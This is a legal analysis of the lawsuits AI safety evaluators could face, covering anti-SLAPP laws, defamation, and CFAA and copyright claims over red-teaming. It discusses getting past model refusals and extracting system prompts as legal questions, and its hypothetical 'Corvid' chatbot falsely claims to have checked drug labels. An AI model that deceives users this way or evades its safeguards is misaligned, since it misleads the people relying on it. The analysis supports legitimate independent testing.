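A month after Linkletter lost his appeal, another defendant won under the same Act. In *Hansman v. Neufeld* (2023), the Supreme Court of Canada restored the first judge's decision to dismiss a defamation suit against Hansman, a former president of a large teachers' union. Hansman had called Neufeld's views bigoted, transphobic and hateful, and had questioned whether Neufeld was fit for elected office.

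The accusations in *Hansman* were much harsher than anything in a training video, but they were opinions on a public matter, which the defence of fair comment protects. The plaintiff therefore had trouble showing that the defendant had no valid defence. The lawsuit also targeted the criticism itself, which counts heavily in the weighing exercise. A company that sues over documents avoids both problems. It doesn't have to show that anything the critic wrote was false or unfair, and it can tell the judge that the critic can still say whatever she likes.

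An AI company could sue a watchdog in the same way. Suppose an outside tester gets early access to a model, finds a confidential manual showing that the company knew about a danger, and posts the whole manual. The upload might get her sued even if her commentary was legally safe. She would be safer if she described the manual, quoted only the lines that proved her point, and relied on public sources where she could. Canadian law recognises a defence for revealing confidential information in the public interest, but only if the disclosure goes no further than necessary.

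This advice has a drawback. X's main complaint against Media Matters was that it had shown readers too little of its evidence, and a company can deny a paraphrase more easily than a document.

An American court might give her even less help with the copyright claim, because copyright is federal law. CCDH, for example, couldn't use California's anti-SLAPP statute against X's federal computer-access claim. In Canada, Proctorio similarly argued that a provincial law can't block claims under the federal Copyright Act. The judge didn't need to decide the point, and the company dropped it on appeal.

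### Coverage in the United States

South Dakota became the 40th state with an anti-SLAPP law in March 2026, according to News/Media Alliance's *Missouri Strengthens Anti-SLAPP Protections, Adopts UPEPA Model* (2026). The District of Columbia also has one. Wyoming does not, but legislators there were working on a bill in August after two earlier ones had failed, Shimizu Harris (2026) reported in *Lawmakers mull new bill to prevent lawsuits aimed at silencing free speech*.

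These laws vary a great deal in strength. *Anti-SLAPP Statutes* (Keating, Knowles-Gardner and Greenberg, 2025), written for the Institute for Free Speech, which campaigns for First Amendment rights, grades the laws enacted before August 15, 2025. At that point, 38 states and the District of Columbia had one.

| Grade | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| A range | 25 |
| B range | 4 |
| C range | 4 |
| D range | 6 |
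| F (no law) | 12 |

By their count, 86% of Americans lived under an anti-SLAPP law, and a little over 56% lived under one graded in the A range. The number of states with a B or better rose from 12 in 2018 to 28 in 2025. The grades measure how well the statutes are written. Statutes score highest if they protect speech on any public matter in any forum and pause the whole lawsuit while the judge decides an anti-SLAPP motion.

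These gaps matter to AI watchdogs. New Mexico protects only speech addressed directly to a government body, so its law probably wouldn't cover a report on a nonprofit's own website. Texas narrowed its statute in 2019, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Recent changes in state anti-SLAPP laws*. Among other changes, it exempted certain trade-secret claims that arise from employment or contract work. If a former engineer leaked documents, an AI company in Texas could probably bring such a claim without facing an anti-SLAPP motion. Virginia's law has no special procedure for ending a suit early, but it lets a judge award legal fees to someone who gets a subpoena quashed under it. Such a rule might have helped Encode, but OpenAI's subpoenas came out of a federal lawsuit, where a state's rule might not have applied.

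Most of the recent improvement comes from the Uniform Public Expression Protection Act, a model law for states to adopt, which the Uniform Law Commission approved in 2020. Once a defendant files a motion under the act, the judge normally pauses the rest of the case. The plaintiff must then make a prima facie case on every essential element of the claim, meaning enough evidence to win if nobody contradicted it. In July 2026, Missouri became the seventeenth state to adopt a version. Its previous law covered only conduct or speech at public hearings.

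The drafters also had to avoid a constitutional problem. In 2015 Washington's highest court struck down the state's 2010 anti-SLAPP law because it let judges settle disputed facts that belonged to a jury. Minnesota's highest court did the same in 2017, according to News/Media Alliance's *Minnesota Adopts the Uniform Public Expression Protection Act as Anti-SLAPP Law*. Under the uniform act, judges apply the ordinary standards for dismissal and summary judgment, but much earlier in the case. Both states have since adopted the uniform act.

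None of this helps a defendant in a federal court that won't apply the state's law, as happened to Media Matters in Texas. In *Gopher Media*, four judges urged the Ninth Circuit to stop applying California's law as well. Congress could solve the problem with a federal statute, but it has never passed one. The latest attempt described by the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Bipartisan bill would protect speech from harassing lawsuits* is the Free Speech Protection Act, which a bipartisan group of one senator and two House members introduced in December 2024, too late for that Congress to pass it. The bill would have paused discovery during an early motion to dismiss and made plaintiffs who lost that motion presumptively liable for legal fees.

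### Britain and the European Union

England and Wales have had an anti-SLAPP law since 2023, but it covers only claims connected with economic crime. The only person to have used it successfully is Dan Neidle, a tax campaigner. A barrister sued him for £8 million over his writing about a tax avoidance scheme, and a judge threw the claim out in 2026. Neidle (2026) says that defending the claim cost him £146,644, which he recovered from the barrister, and that his case was unusually easy because the barrister had no lawyer and behaved recklessly.

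On November 27, 2026, the UK government backed a bill from the Conservative MP Sir John Whittingdale that would extend the law to all public-interest speech, according to the Ministry of Justice's *New protections will stop powerful figures silencing scrutiny* (2026). Under the *Strategic Litigation Against Public Participation (No. 2) Bill*, a judge could strike out a claim only after classifying it as a SLAPP. To do that, the judge would have to reasonably conclude that the claimant meant to cause harm, such as expense or distress, beyond what properly conducted litigation ordinarily involves. The claimant would then have to show that it was more likely than not to win, and the judge would weigh the public interest.

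Claimants face a much tougher merits test than in British Columbia, but it is also harder for defendants to have a claim classified as a SLAPP. Linkletter would probably have failed to do so, since his judge rejected the idea that Proctorio had sued to silence him. A rival bill in the House of Lords followed the Canadian model and required no proof of abuse.

Neidle thinks a clever lawyer will conduct an abusive claim politely. Inforrm's *SLAPPs* (2026), a post on a media law blog that opposes the bill, agrees that misconduct in court isn't the real problem, because an ordinary defamation suit is already ruinous. Both are a little too pessimistic about the bill's text, because a judge could also consider whether the claimant had picked the poorest available defendant or had sued over the same matter in another country, as X's companies did to Media Matters. But the bill couldn't help a critic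 who withdrew a report after a threatening letter, since there would be no claim to strike out.

The European Union adopted its own anti-SLAPP directive in April 2024 and gave member states until May 7, 2026 to write it into national law. Under the directive, courts can dismiss a suit over public participation early if it is "manifestly unfounded", and can make the claimant pay the costs. The directive covers only cross-border cases, which exclude disputes where both sides are based in the country where the court sits and everything else relevant happened there too. A French company's suit against a French nonprofit in Paris over a purely French matter would fall outside it unless France extended the protections to domestic cases.

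A suit in Dublin against an American watchdog would count as cross-border, but the watchdog could get it dismissed early only if the claim was "manifestly unfounded". A company with detailed internal data, like X's data on the Media Matters account, could probably show that its claim was at least arguable.

### Whether the laws work

Keating and colleagues estimate that the median cost of defeating a meritless defamation suit is $39,000. A law that ended such suits at the first hearing could save much of that. But costs can be high even with an anti-SLAPP law. Neidle and CCDH both had one and won, yet Neidle's costs were several times the median and CCDH asked for $300,000.

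In Europe the most-cited figures on SLAPPs come from the Coalition Against SLAPPs in Europe (CASE), a group of campaigning organisations that has catalogued more than a thousand lawsuits since 2010. In a 2024 report cited by Inforrm, Paul Wragg of the University of Leeds found serious weaknesses in these data. Any such count depends on someone deciding that a suit is abusive, often before a court has ruled. A rising total may also mean that campaigners have become better at finding cases. Even a perfect count wouldn't show whether a law reduces abusive suits. Sarah Sackman, the British minister responsible for the bill, admitted that "the true scale of SLAPPs is difficult to measure".

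Dismissal rates are hard to interpret too. If judges grant most anti-SLAPP motions, the law may be working well, or it may be failing to deter hopeless claims. A strong law could also lower the dismissal rate, because plaintiffs with the weakest cases would not sue, leaving judges with closer cases.

Changes in the law offer a better test. Washington had no general anti-SLAPP procedure between 2015 and 2021, and Minnesota had none between 2017 and 2024, so researchers could compare how many defamation suits people filed there before, during and after those years. They would have to include federal cases, since some plaintiffs would file in federal court to escape the state law. They would also miss every critic who backed down after receiving a lawyer's letter. If filings fell, they would have to work out how many of the missing suits would have deserved to succeed.

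### Objections

The plaintiff's claim isn't always weak. Linkletter's application delayed Proctorio's claim for more than three years, although two courts thought the claim had a real prospect of success. The early court order protected Proctorio in the meantime, but a plaintiff who had lost a job over a false accusation would just have had to wait. The Supreme Court of Canada has warned that these procedures must not unduly deprive people with legitimate claims of the chance to pursue them.

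The plaintiff isn't always the richer party. Inforrm complains that nobody in the November debate asked what would happen to an ordinary person with a good claim. Under the British bill, once a judge classified a claim as a SLAPP, the defendant wouldn't have to pay the claimant's costs unless the defendant's own misconduct justified it. A claimant of modest means could therefore be right about the facts, win at trial and still lose money. The bill's defenders can answer that this would happen only to people who had abused the process, but a judge could find abuse in "any" of the claimant's behaviour, so one badly judged step might be enough.

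Large companies can use these laws too, because the protection depends on the kind of speech, not the size of the speaker. Suppose an AI company publicly accused an independent tester of faking her results, and she sued it for defamation. Under a strong statute, the company could pause discovery immediately. If the court treated her as a public figure, she would have to produce evidence of what the company knew before she could demand the emails that might contain it. If she failed, she could have to pay the company's legal fees.

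## Defamation claims over published research findings

MeetingTV, a small American video-meeting company, is suing the security firm Koi Security over a research report it says was false, a claim X avoided making against the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The report, published on December 30, 2025, described DarkSpectre, Koi's name for a hacking operation it linked to China. Koi put a MeetingTV domain on its list of indicators of compromise, the web addresses and other traces that network administrators use to decide what to block. Security companies around the world then began blocking MeetingTV. Its chief executive, Michael Robertson, says Koi never contacted him before publishing. He learned about the report only when one of the companies blocking MeetingTV explained why, according to Techzine's *Koi Security sued over alleged AI-generated report*.

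On February 12, 2026, Koi removed one domain from the report and added that it had found "no evidence" connecting that domain to the hackers. Some of the blocks stayed in place. MeetingTV sued Koi and its four founders on March 18 in a federal court in Southern California. In May it added Palo Alto Networks, which had bought Koi in April for $400 million, as a defendant. MeetingTV wants a retraction, compensation and punitive damages.

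Koi's report connected two hacking campaigns through a browser extension that MeetingTV says doesn't exist. MeetingTV believes Wings, Koi's AI analysis system, made it up. But Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings* notes that MeetingTV has filed no direct evidence that Wings did so. MeetingTV infers it from discrepancies in the report, which human error could also have caused.

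In April, Koi asked the court to dismiss the suit, and Palo Alto asked again around the end of June, after MeetingTV amended its complaint. They argue that security research is speech on a public issue, that researchers need protection when they make honest mistakes, and that Koi never accused MeetingTV of being the hacker. "The report is safety research, not competitive mudslinging," Palo Alto wrote, as quoted in Calcalist's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI error*. The request still appears to be pending.

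### What a company must prove

A company suing for defamation in the United States has to prove four things.

A defamation claim requires a false statement of fact about the company that would damage its reputation. If the subject is of public concern, the company generally has to prove that the statement was false. Small errors don't make a statement false if its substance is right. Koi's correction will make it hard to defend the listing as accurate, so the argument is likely to be about what the listing meant. Koi can say that it listed an address without accusing its owner of anything, since hackers often use servers that belong to innocent people. MeetingTV can answer that its customers saw a warning that its site was dangerous.

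The defendant must have published the statement, which only means communicating it to someone other than the company, so a watchdog that sends a draft to the company alone has not published it. Sending the draft is usually wise, but if the company replies with proof that a sentence is wrong and the watchdog publishes the sentence anyway, the reply becomes evidence against the watchdog.

The company must also prove fault. A private person or business usually has to show at least negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A public figure has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Lawyers call this standard actual malice, though it doesn't require spite. The Supreme Court set the rule for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and, according to ABA Journal, later extended it to public figures outside government.

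A leading AI developer that campaigns on AI regulation would almost certainly count as a public figure in a dispute about the safety of its models. MeetingTV probably would not, so it may have to prove only negligence. But it is seeking punitive damages, and under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), even a private plaintiff generally must prove actual malice to win those over speech on a public issue.

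A company suing for defamation must prove harm, though courts sometimes presume it. Koi says that other firms had their own reasons to block MeetingTV, including complaints about the platform and a separate finding by the security company Proofpoint. Robertson says he resolved the Proofpoint matter quickly. If the statement attacks a product and not the company behind it, the claim may be business disparagement instead, as in X's suit against Media Matters.

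### How much protection actual malice gives

The Supreme Court held in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that a critic is legally reckless only if they had serious doubts about a statement and published it anyway. Carelessness, such as failing to investigate, isn't enough by itself, although deliberately avoiding the truth can be.

The Supreme Court case closest to a dispute over an AI evaluation is *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), which concerned a loudspeaker review. In 1970 *Consumer Reports* wrote that the sound of individual instruments played through a Bose model tended to wander "about the room", when the testers had heard it move along the wall between the speakers. A trial judge decided that the engineer responsible must have known the sentence was wrong. The Supreme Court disagreed, because he had been trying to describe an ambiguous experience and had chosen his words badly. An evaluator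 who calls a model's answer "evasive" when "incomplete" would have been more accurate is in much the same position.

The rule survived a challenge in 2026. Alan Dershowitz, who defended Donald Trump in his 2020 impeachment trial, sued CNN for $300 million over its coverage of his remarks to the Senate. He lost because he had no evidence that any CNN commentator seriously doubted their account of those remarks, as CNN stressed in its brief, quoted by the National Constitution Center. Dershowitz then asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Sullivan*. On June 29 the Court refused to hear the case in a brief, unexplained order (Whitehurst, 2026).

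Only Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch dissented from the refusal to hear the case, and four justices must agree before the Court takes one. Thomas (2026), in *Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc*, wrote that the actual malice rule bears "no relation to the text, history, or structure" of the Constitution, and that the founding generation thought public figures had, if anything, stronger claims than others. A refusal sets no precedent, so the Court could still take up the question later, but for now judges have to apply the rule. In October 2026 a federal judge ruled against a former Dominion Voting Systems executive who had sued over a film about the 2020 election, and actual malice was the decisive question (Johnson (2026), in *Lawsuit against Ex-Overstock CEO tied to 2020 election film falls apart*).

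Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt that the actual malice rule keeps powerful people from burdening their critics with expensive litigation. The rule makes such suits hard to win but is less effective at keeping them short, because courts need evidence of what the critic believed. Dershowitz's suit against CNN, for example, dates from 2020. If the Supreme Court abandoned the rule, an AI company might only have to show that a watchdog was careless.

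### Reports drafted with AI tools

A watchdog that uses a language model to summarise filings or draft a report is responsible for what it publishes, and it can't defend a false sentence by saying the software wrote it. Its use of the software is relevant only to whether it was at fault in publishing the sentence.

AI companies sued over their own chatbots' statements have better defences than watchdogs sued over their reports. The law firm Crowell & Moring lists several, including that a hallucination involves no human choice, so nobody had the required state of mind, and that disclaimers tell readers not to treat the output as fact. A Georgia judge accepted much of this reasoning in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings about errors and soon worked out that the answer was wrong.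 A watchdog's report, by contrast, reaches readers as a finished document that the organisation vouches for.

The same law firm notes that standard industry guidance is to check a model's output before relying on it. A private company like MeetingTV could use this guidance to show that a group that skipped the check was negligent.

An AI developer would have a harder time if it had to prove actual malice. Knowing that language models sometimes invent things probably doesn't amount to serious doubt about a particular sentence. The case would be much stronger if a colleague had flagged the sentence, or if the group had looked for the source, failed to find it and published anyway. Drafts, comments and chat logs could be evidence of either. A developer might also find it awkward to sue if its own model had invented the claim.

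Someone should therefore check every statement about a named company against the original document and record the check. The appendices need the same care, since MeetingTV's trouble started with an entry in a list. Other security firms' products relied on such lists to decide what to block, so Koi's correction didn't undo the damage. A watchdog that publishes a database of AI incidents or a ranking of unsafe models could have the same problem, so it should send corrections to anyone it knows is using the data.

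### Facts, and opinions drawn from disclosed facts

A court can't declare an opinion false, but in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court held that a writer can be liable for a statement labeled as opinion if it implies a false fact. The case concerned a newspaper columnist who had implied that a wrestling coach lied under oath. Similarly, "In my opinion, this company hides its test results" suggests that the writer knows of hidden results.

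A defamation claim over a conclusion is weaker when the writer sets out the facts behind it and those facts are accurate. Readers can then see that the conclusion is the writer's own judgement, and they can reject it.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, reached a similar result in a case about a scientific article, *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013). ONY made a drug that helps premature babies breathe. A competitor paid for a study of hospital records, and the authors reported in a medical journal that babies given ONY's drug were almost 50% more likely to die than babies given the competitor's. ONY sued for false advertising and injurious falsehood, a relative of defamation. It said the authors had ignored data on the length of babies' hospital stays that would have shown the groups weren't comparable.

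Judge Gerard Lynch accepted that scientific conclusions can in principle be proved wrong. But he thought other scientists should test them in the journals, since judges and juries are badly placed to settle an ongoing scientific dispute. He therefore treated the conclusions like opinions. ONY had not alleged that anyone fabricated data, and the authors had accurately described their data and method and disclosed their funding. Cornerstone could also promote the article, as long as it did not misstate the findings.

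This reasoning suits AI evaluation well, because researchers disagree about how to measure things like deception. But it doesn't protect a researcher who makes up results or, in some courts, one who is selling something. In *Eastman Chemical v. PlastiPure* (2014), the Fifth Circuit refused to extend *ONY* to a company that told potential customers in its marketing that a competitor's plastic released hormone-like chemicals. An evaluator that sells safety testing should therefore keep its findings about other companies out of its sales material. Koi sells security products, which helps explain Palo Alto's line about "competitive mudslinging."

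ShotSpotter, which sells a system that uses microphones and software to detect gunshots, sued Vice Media for $300 million over a 2021 news article headlined *Police Are Telling ShotSpotter to Alter Evidence From Gunshot-Detecting AI*. The reporter drew on court filings from criminal cases, including one in Chicago in which an analyst had reclassified a sound that the software had labelled a firework. ShotSpotter said that such reviews were a normal part of its service, that it had never altered evidence for the police, and that Vice had in effect accused it of a crime. A Delaware judge dismissed the suit in June 2022, before discovery.

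American law generally protects a fair and accurate account of official records, even if an allegation in them later turns out to be wrong. A watchdog that reports a lawsuit's allegations about an AI company can rely on this protection if it attributes them to the lawsuit, but may lose it if it repeats them as its own findings. The protection does not cover a researcher's own test results.

Francesca Gino was a Harvard Business School professor known for research on honesty. In June 2023, three academics who write the blog Data Colada published four posts presenting evidence that someone had tampered with the data in papers she had co-written. For one paper, they used a hidden record inside an Excel file to show that rows had moved from one experimental group to another. Gino denied wrongdoing and sued them and Harvard for $25 million.

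Judge Myong Joun dismissed Francesca Gino's defamation claims against Harvard and the Data Colada bloggers in September 2024 but let her continue with contract claims against Harvard. He treated her as a public figure and held that the bloggers' conclusions were protected because their posts laid out the evidence for readers to judge, showing the spreadsheets and explaining each inference. The bloggers' defence was still expensive, and supporters raised more than $300,000 for it.

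A charge of fraud without that kind of support can reach a jury. In 2012 two commentators accused the climate scientist Michael Mann of misconduct over his graph of past temperatures, which one of them called "fraudulent". The District of Columbia's highest court let the case proceed in 2016, partly because several investigations had found no misconduct and the writers knew about them. In 2024 a jury found both men liable. It awarded Mann $1 in compensation from each, plus punitive damages of $1,000 from one and $1 million from the other, though a judge later cut the larger sum to $5,000. Mann's critics and Gino's were both writing about academic research on a public issue, but only Gino's critics, Data Colada, had examined the data itself and shown readers what they found.

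### Rewriting a risky sentence

Suppose an evaluator has tested Corvid, an imaginary chatbot made by an imaginary company called Halden, and her draft contains this sentence:

> Halden's chatbot lies to patients about drug doses, and the company released it anyway.

She could write this instead:

> On March 3–5 we asked Corvid for the maximum daily dose of 20 common medicines, 25 times each, using a paid account with default settings. Of the 500 answers, 46 gave a higher dose than the official label. Of those 46, 31 also included a claim to have checked the label, although Corvid had no internet access. We think "deceptive" is a fair word for that. We did not test conversations with real patients, and we do not know whether Halden had seen the problem before release. All 500 answers are in the appendix.

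The riskiest words in the original are "released it anyway", because they imply that Halden knew. That is a factual accusation about the company itself, and the evaluator has no evidence for it. She has to drop the accusation unless she can quote an internal memo that proves it.

The phrase "to patients" was false because no patients took part. X makes a similar complaint about Media Matters. The new version describes how the evaluator ran the test.

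"Lies" suggests intent to deceive, which a judge might treat as a claim of fact. "Deceptive" is still harsh, but it now refers to 31 answers that anyone can read. Halden can argue that the model was only confused, and a reader may agree, but that is a disagreement about how to interpret published answers, similar to the one in *ONY*.

The numbers are still factual claims, so the rewrite makes it more important to count correctly. If only 26 answers were wrong, the report would contain a false statement. Halden, as a public figure, would then have to show that the evaluator knew the figure was false or seriously doubted it, and a full appendix and a list of limits would make that difficult. A smaller company might only have to show that the evaluator was careless. She may need to withhold some answers from the appendix, for example because they would help someone poison people. If so, she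 should describe what is missing and offer to show it to Halden, since the protection for opinions depends on readers knowing what the conclusion is based on.

The headline and any social media posts need the same treatment. If she posts "Halden's chatbot lies to patients" with a link, many people will read only the post, and Halden could sue over the post itself.

### No known suit by an AI developer

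As of early December 2026, no AI developer is known to have sued a safety group or outside evaluator for defamation, or to have publicly threatened to. The closest case is probably ShotSpotter, whose target was a news organisation. OpenAI demanded the records of seven critics but did not claim that any of them had defamed it.

Large developers have reasons to avoid such a suit, since they would face the same burden of proof and risk of discovery that X would have faced in a defamation suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate. A private threat is much less risky. Lawyers' letters rarely become public unless the recipient publishes them, so nobody can say how many evaluators have softened or withdrawn a finding after receiving one.

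## Whether testing an AI model against its rules counts as hacking

OpenAI described the testing of its models as hacking in a copyright case brought by a newspaper. The New York Times sued in December 2023 and attached more than 100 pages of examples of OpenAI's technology reproducing Times articles. In February 2024 OpenAI asked a judge in Manhattan to dismiss parts of the case and wrote that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products." The motion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024), alleged that the hired tester had needed tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug and broken the terms of use.

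Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times 'Hacked' ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) notes that OpenAI did not accuse the Times of breaking any anti-hacking law. Engineers often use "prompt hacking" as slang for wording a request so that a model does something its makers didn't intend. OpenAI's main point was that the Times's results were "highly anomalous". But a few long verbatim passages are enough to show that the model had memorised the articles, however rarely customers would see them.

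The Times called OpenAI's hacking accusation "as irrelevant as it is false", according to Law360's *NY Times Says OpenAI Is 'Grandstanding' In Dismissal Bid* (2024). The Times also said GPT-4 would produce memorised stories when given the first few words or sentences of an article, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024) reported. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reported that when Judge Sidney Stein let much of the suit go ahead in April 2025, he cited the plaintiffs' many examples, including the exhibit OpenAI had attacked. He was ruling only on motions to dismiss, so he did not need to decide whether the testing was improper.

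An independent tester without the Times's lawyers would have more to fear from such an accusation, since US hacking laws allow prison sentences as well as damages.

### Authorisation under the CFAA

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1986. The part that matters most to testers makes it an offence to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. The law covers practically any computer connected to the internet. A first offence of this kind usually carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for financial gain, was furthering another crime or tort, or took information worth more than $5,000.

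A company can also sue under the CFAA, but normally only if it lost at least $5,000 within a year. The costs of responding to the intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring the system count towards that sum, as does revenue lost while a service was down. X's claim against the Center for Countering Digital Hate failed on this loss requirement.

Congress never defined "authorization", but it defined exceeding authorised access as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". For years courts disagreed about whether someone with a valid password could break the law by using it for a forbidden purpose.

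In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court voted six to three to reverse a Georgia police sergeant's conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The sergeant, Nathan Van Buren, had looked up a licence plate in a police database in exchange for money from a man who was working with the FBI. Van Buren had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work.

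Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. Misusing information they are allowed to open is not a CFAA offence, however bad the motive. She described this as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot get into a system or an area of it. She noted that the government's reading would make a criminal of an employee who read the news on an office computer against company policy.

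Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, thought the majority had ignored how permission ordinarily works. For example, a parking attendant may drive a customer's car to the garage but not take it for a joyride. An AI company could make the same argument about a customer who signs up for a writing assistant and then tries to get it to produce bomb-making instructions.

In a footnote, Barrett wrote that the Court was not deciding whether only technical barriers can close a gate or whether a contract or policy can too. Her examples suggest that a rule about how people may use a service doesn't close a gate. A clause that bars a whole group, such as a company's competitors, from opening accounts would be a closer case.

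In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to create fictitious employers and job seekers on recruitment sites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated. The sites' terms prohibited false information, so the researchers, represented by the ACLU, asked a federal trial court in Washington to protect them from prosecution. Judge John Bates held that breaking the terms of a website open to the public does not by itself violate the CFAA. Otherwise, he reasoned, private companies could write criminal law in documents that hardly anyone reads and that can change at any time. Because of this holding, he did not need to decide whether the First Amendment protected the research.

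In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit went further for web pages that anyone can read without a password. hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which workers might leave. LinkedIn sent a letter telling it to stop, and hiQ sued to keep its access. The court reasoned that public pages have no access barrier, so hiQ had probably not broken the CFAA by ignoring the letter.

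hiQ still lost. Later in 2022 the trial judge ruled that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by having contractors use fake accounts. hiQ then agreed to a judgment of $500,000 and a permanent ban on scraping the site. The agreed judgment also treated hiQ as liable under the CFAA for the fake accounts, which had reached pages behind LinkedIn's login. Because hiQ consented to it, that part has little value as precedent.

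### Forbidden prompts from an ordinary account

A tester with an ordinary account who sends prompts that the terms forbid has a strong defence under the CFAA, because the company gave her a login and had not revoked her access when she used it. The Ninth Circuit had already held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough by itself for liability, and *Van Buren* strengthens that position.

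The company's best answer is that its safeguards are a gate. It designed the model to refuse certain requests, and a refusal is a technical barrier, unlike a clause in a contract. It can argue that by getting past that barrier, the tester obtained information she was not entitled to.

But unlike a login, which checks who someone is, a safeguard usually reacts to what someone asks, so the same customer may get an answer to one question and a refusal to the next. The model also composes each answer as new text, and there is no file of forbidden answers to open, so it would be odd to call what the model can write an off-limits area of the computer.

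Her defence is weaker if the prompt extracts something the company stored and meant to hide, such as the confidential instructions it gives the model before each conversation. OpenEvidence, which makes a chatbot for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in 2025, partly under the CFAA. It alleged that Pathway had used someone else's medical identification number to get in and had then used prompts to extract the chatbot's instructions. The suit is a poor guide to how a court would treat a researcher using her own name, because it involves alleged impersonation and a commercial rival. No court is known to have decided whether a model's safeguards are a gate in the *Van Buren* sense.

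A company could also sue under state law. California's computer crime statute applies to someone who knowingly accesses a computer and takes or uses data without permission. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a person can violate it even with a valid login. A company can also sue under it without showing a $5,000 loss. Both points make it a more promising claim than the CFAA against a customer who broke the terms, although the customer could argue that by selling her the model's answers, the company gave her permission to take them.

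### A new account after a ban

The tester's position is much worse if the company closes her account and she returns under a new name. The main precedent is again *Power Ventures*. Power ran a website that let people manage several social networks in one place, and it entered Facebook accounts with their owners' permission. Facebook sent it a letter demanding that it stop, then blocked its internet addresses, but Power got round the blocks. The Ninth Circuit held that Power had acted without authorisation from the moment it received the letter. The court also counted the time Facebook's staff spent investigating and responding as a loss. Power and its chief executive eventually owed about $80,000.

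An AI service that requires a login is more like Facebook than like LinkedIn's public profiles. When the Ninth Circuit ruled for hiQ, it distinguished *Power Ventures* because Facebook required a login.

A banned tester who opens a new account under a false name, as the *Sandvig* researchers planned to do, could still argue that the gate is up because the company lets anyone with an email address sign up. But those researchers had not been told to leave. Much may depend on what the company told her. An automated notice that an account has closed for "unusual activity" may show only that the company closed the account, while a lawyer's letter that names her and withdraws permission to use the service leaves little doubt that she herself is barred. No court is known to have decided whether an automated ban from an AI service withdraws authorisation from the person or only closes the account.

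### Another user's data

Suppose a tester finds a flaw that lets her open other customers' stored conversations. These are clearly off limits to her, so reading them on purpose exceeds her authorised access, even though her own account is valid and even if nothing in the system blocks her.

The researcher's intention does matter. If a fault displays a stranger's conversation on her screen, she has not intentionally accessed it, but her access becomes intentional if she then retrieves more conversations to find out how many customers the fault affects. She can usually demonstrate the fault by testing a second account of her own or the account of a colleague who has agreed to it.

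In 2013 a judge sentenced Andrew Auernheimer to 41 months in prison after he and a partner collected more than 100,000 iPad owners' email addresses from AT&T's website and gave them to a journalist. The site revealed the addresses to anyone who sent it the right number. His lawyers argued that AT&T had in effect published them. An appeals court reversed his conviction in 2014 without deciding that question, because the government had tried him in the wrong state.

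### The Justice Department's policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. It defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must use the results mainly to promote the security or safety of that kind of device or service, or of its users. The policy does not cover someone who finds a flaw in order to extort money from the owner.

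A tester who discovers that customers can read each other's conversations fits this definition well, so the conduct that most clearly breaks the statute also has the clearest protection from federal prosecution. A tester who finds that a chatbot prefers men when ranking job applicants has discovered a serious defect, but not obviously a security flaw. It is harder to say whether a model that gives dangerous instructions has a security flaw. The company probably treats a way past its safeguards as a vulnerability to fix, but the harmful answer itself doesn't expose anyone's computer or data.

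Researchers often use the same techniques whatever they are looking for. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes a study in which researchers tested models with prompts in thirteen categories, from malware and fraud to hate speech and political lobbying. The Office saw no meaningful difference in how they tested each category. The Justice Department's definition of security research might cover the malware tests but not the hate speech tests.

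Another part of the policy narrows this gap. Prosecutors should not charge someone merely for breaking a public website's terms of service, and the department's examples include creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing and rental sites. That covers the *Sandvig* researchers and probably most people who send an AI model forbidden prompts from an ordinary account.

The protection for terms violations ends once a person has received and understood a company's unambiguous written demand to stop, because the department then considers them unauthorised. A banned tester studying bias could therefore fall outside both parts of the policy, while one looking for security flaws might still be protected as a good-faith researcher.

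The department has shown sympathy for wider protection. In April 2024 John Lynch, who led its computer crime section, wrote to the Copyright Office about the value of research into whether AI systems are trustworthy and safe. Later that year the department was exploring protections under the CFAA for people who disclose flaws in AI systems, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. The department is not known to have published any change extending its 2022 policy to tests for bias or harmful output.

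Even a broader policy would bind only federal prosecutors, and the department could withdraw it at any time. It would not stop state prosecutors from bringing charges or companies from suing.

### Section 1201 and locks on copyrighted software

Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress added it in 1998, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, when film studios and record companies were worried about copying. Because software is also copyrighted, the ban covers locks on computer programs.

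A company suing under section 1201, unlike one suing under the CFAA, doesn't have to prove any loss, because a court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If each of a tester's 1,000 prompts counted as an act, she would owe at least $200,000, unless the court reduced the sum because she had no reason to know she was breaking the law.

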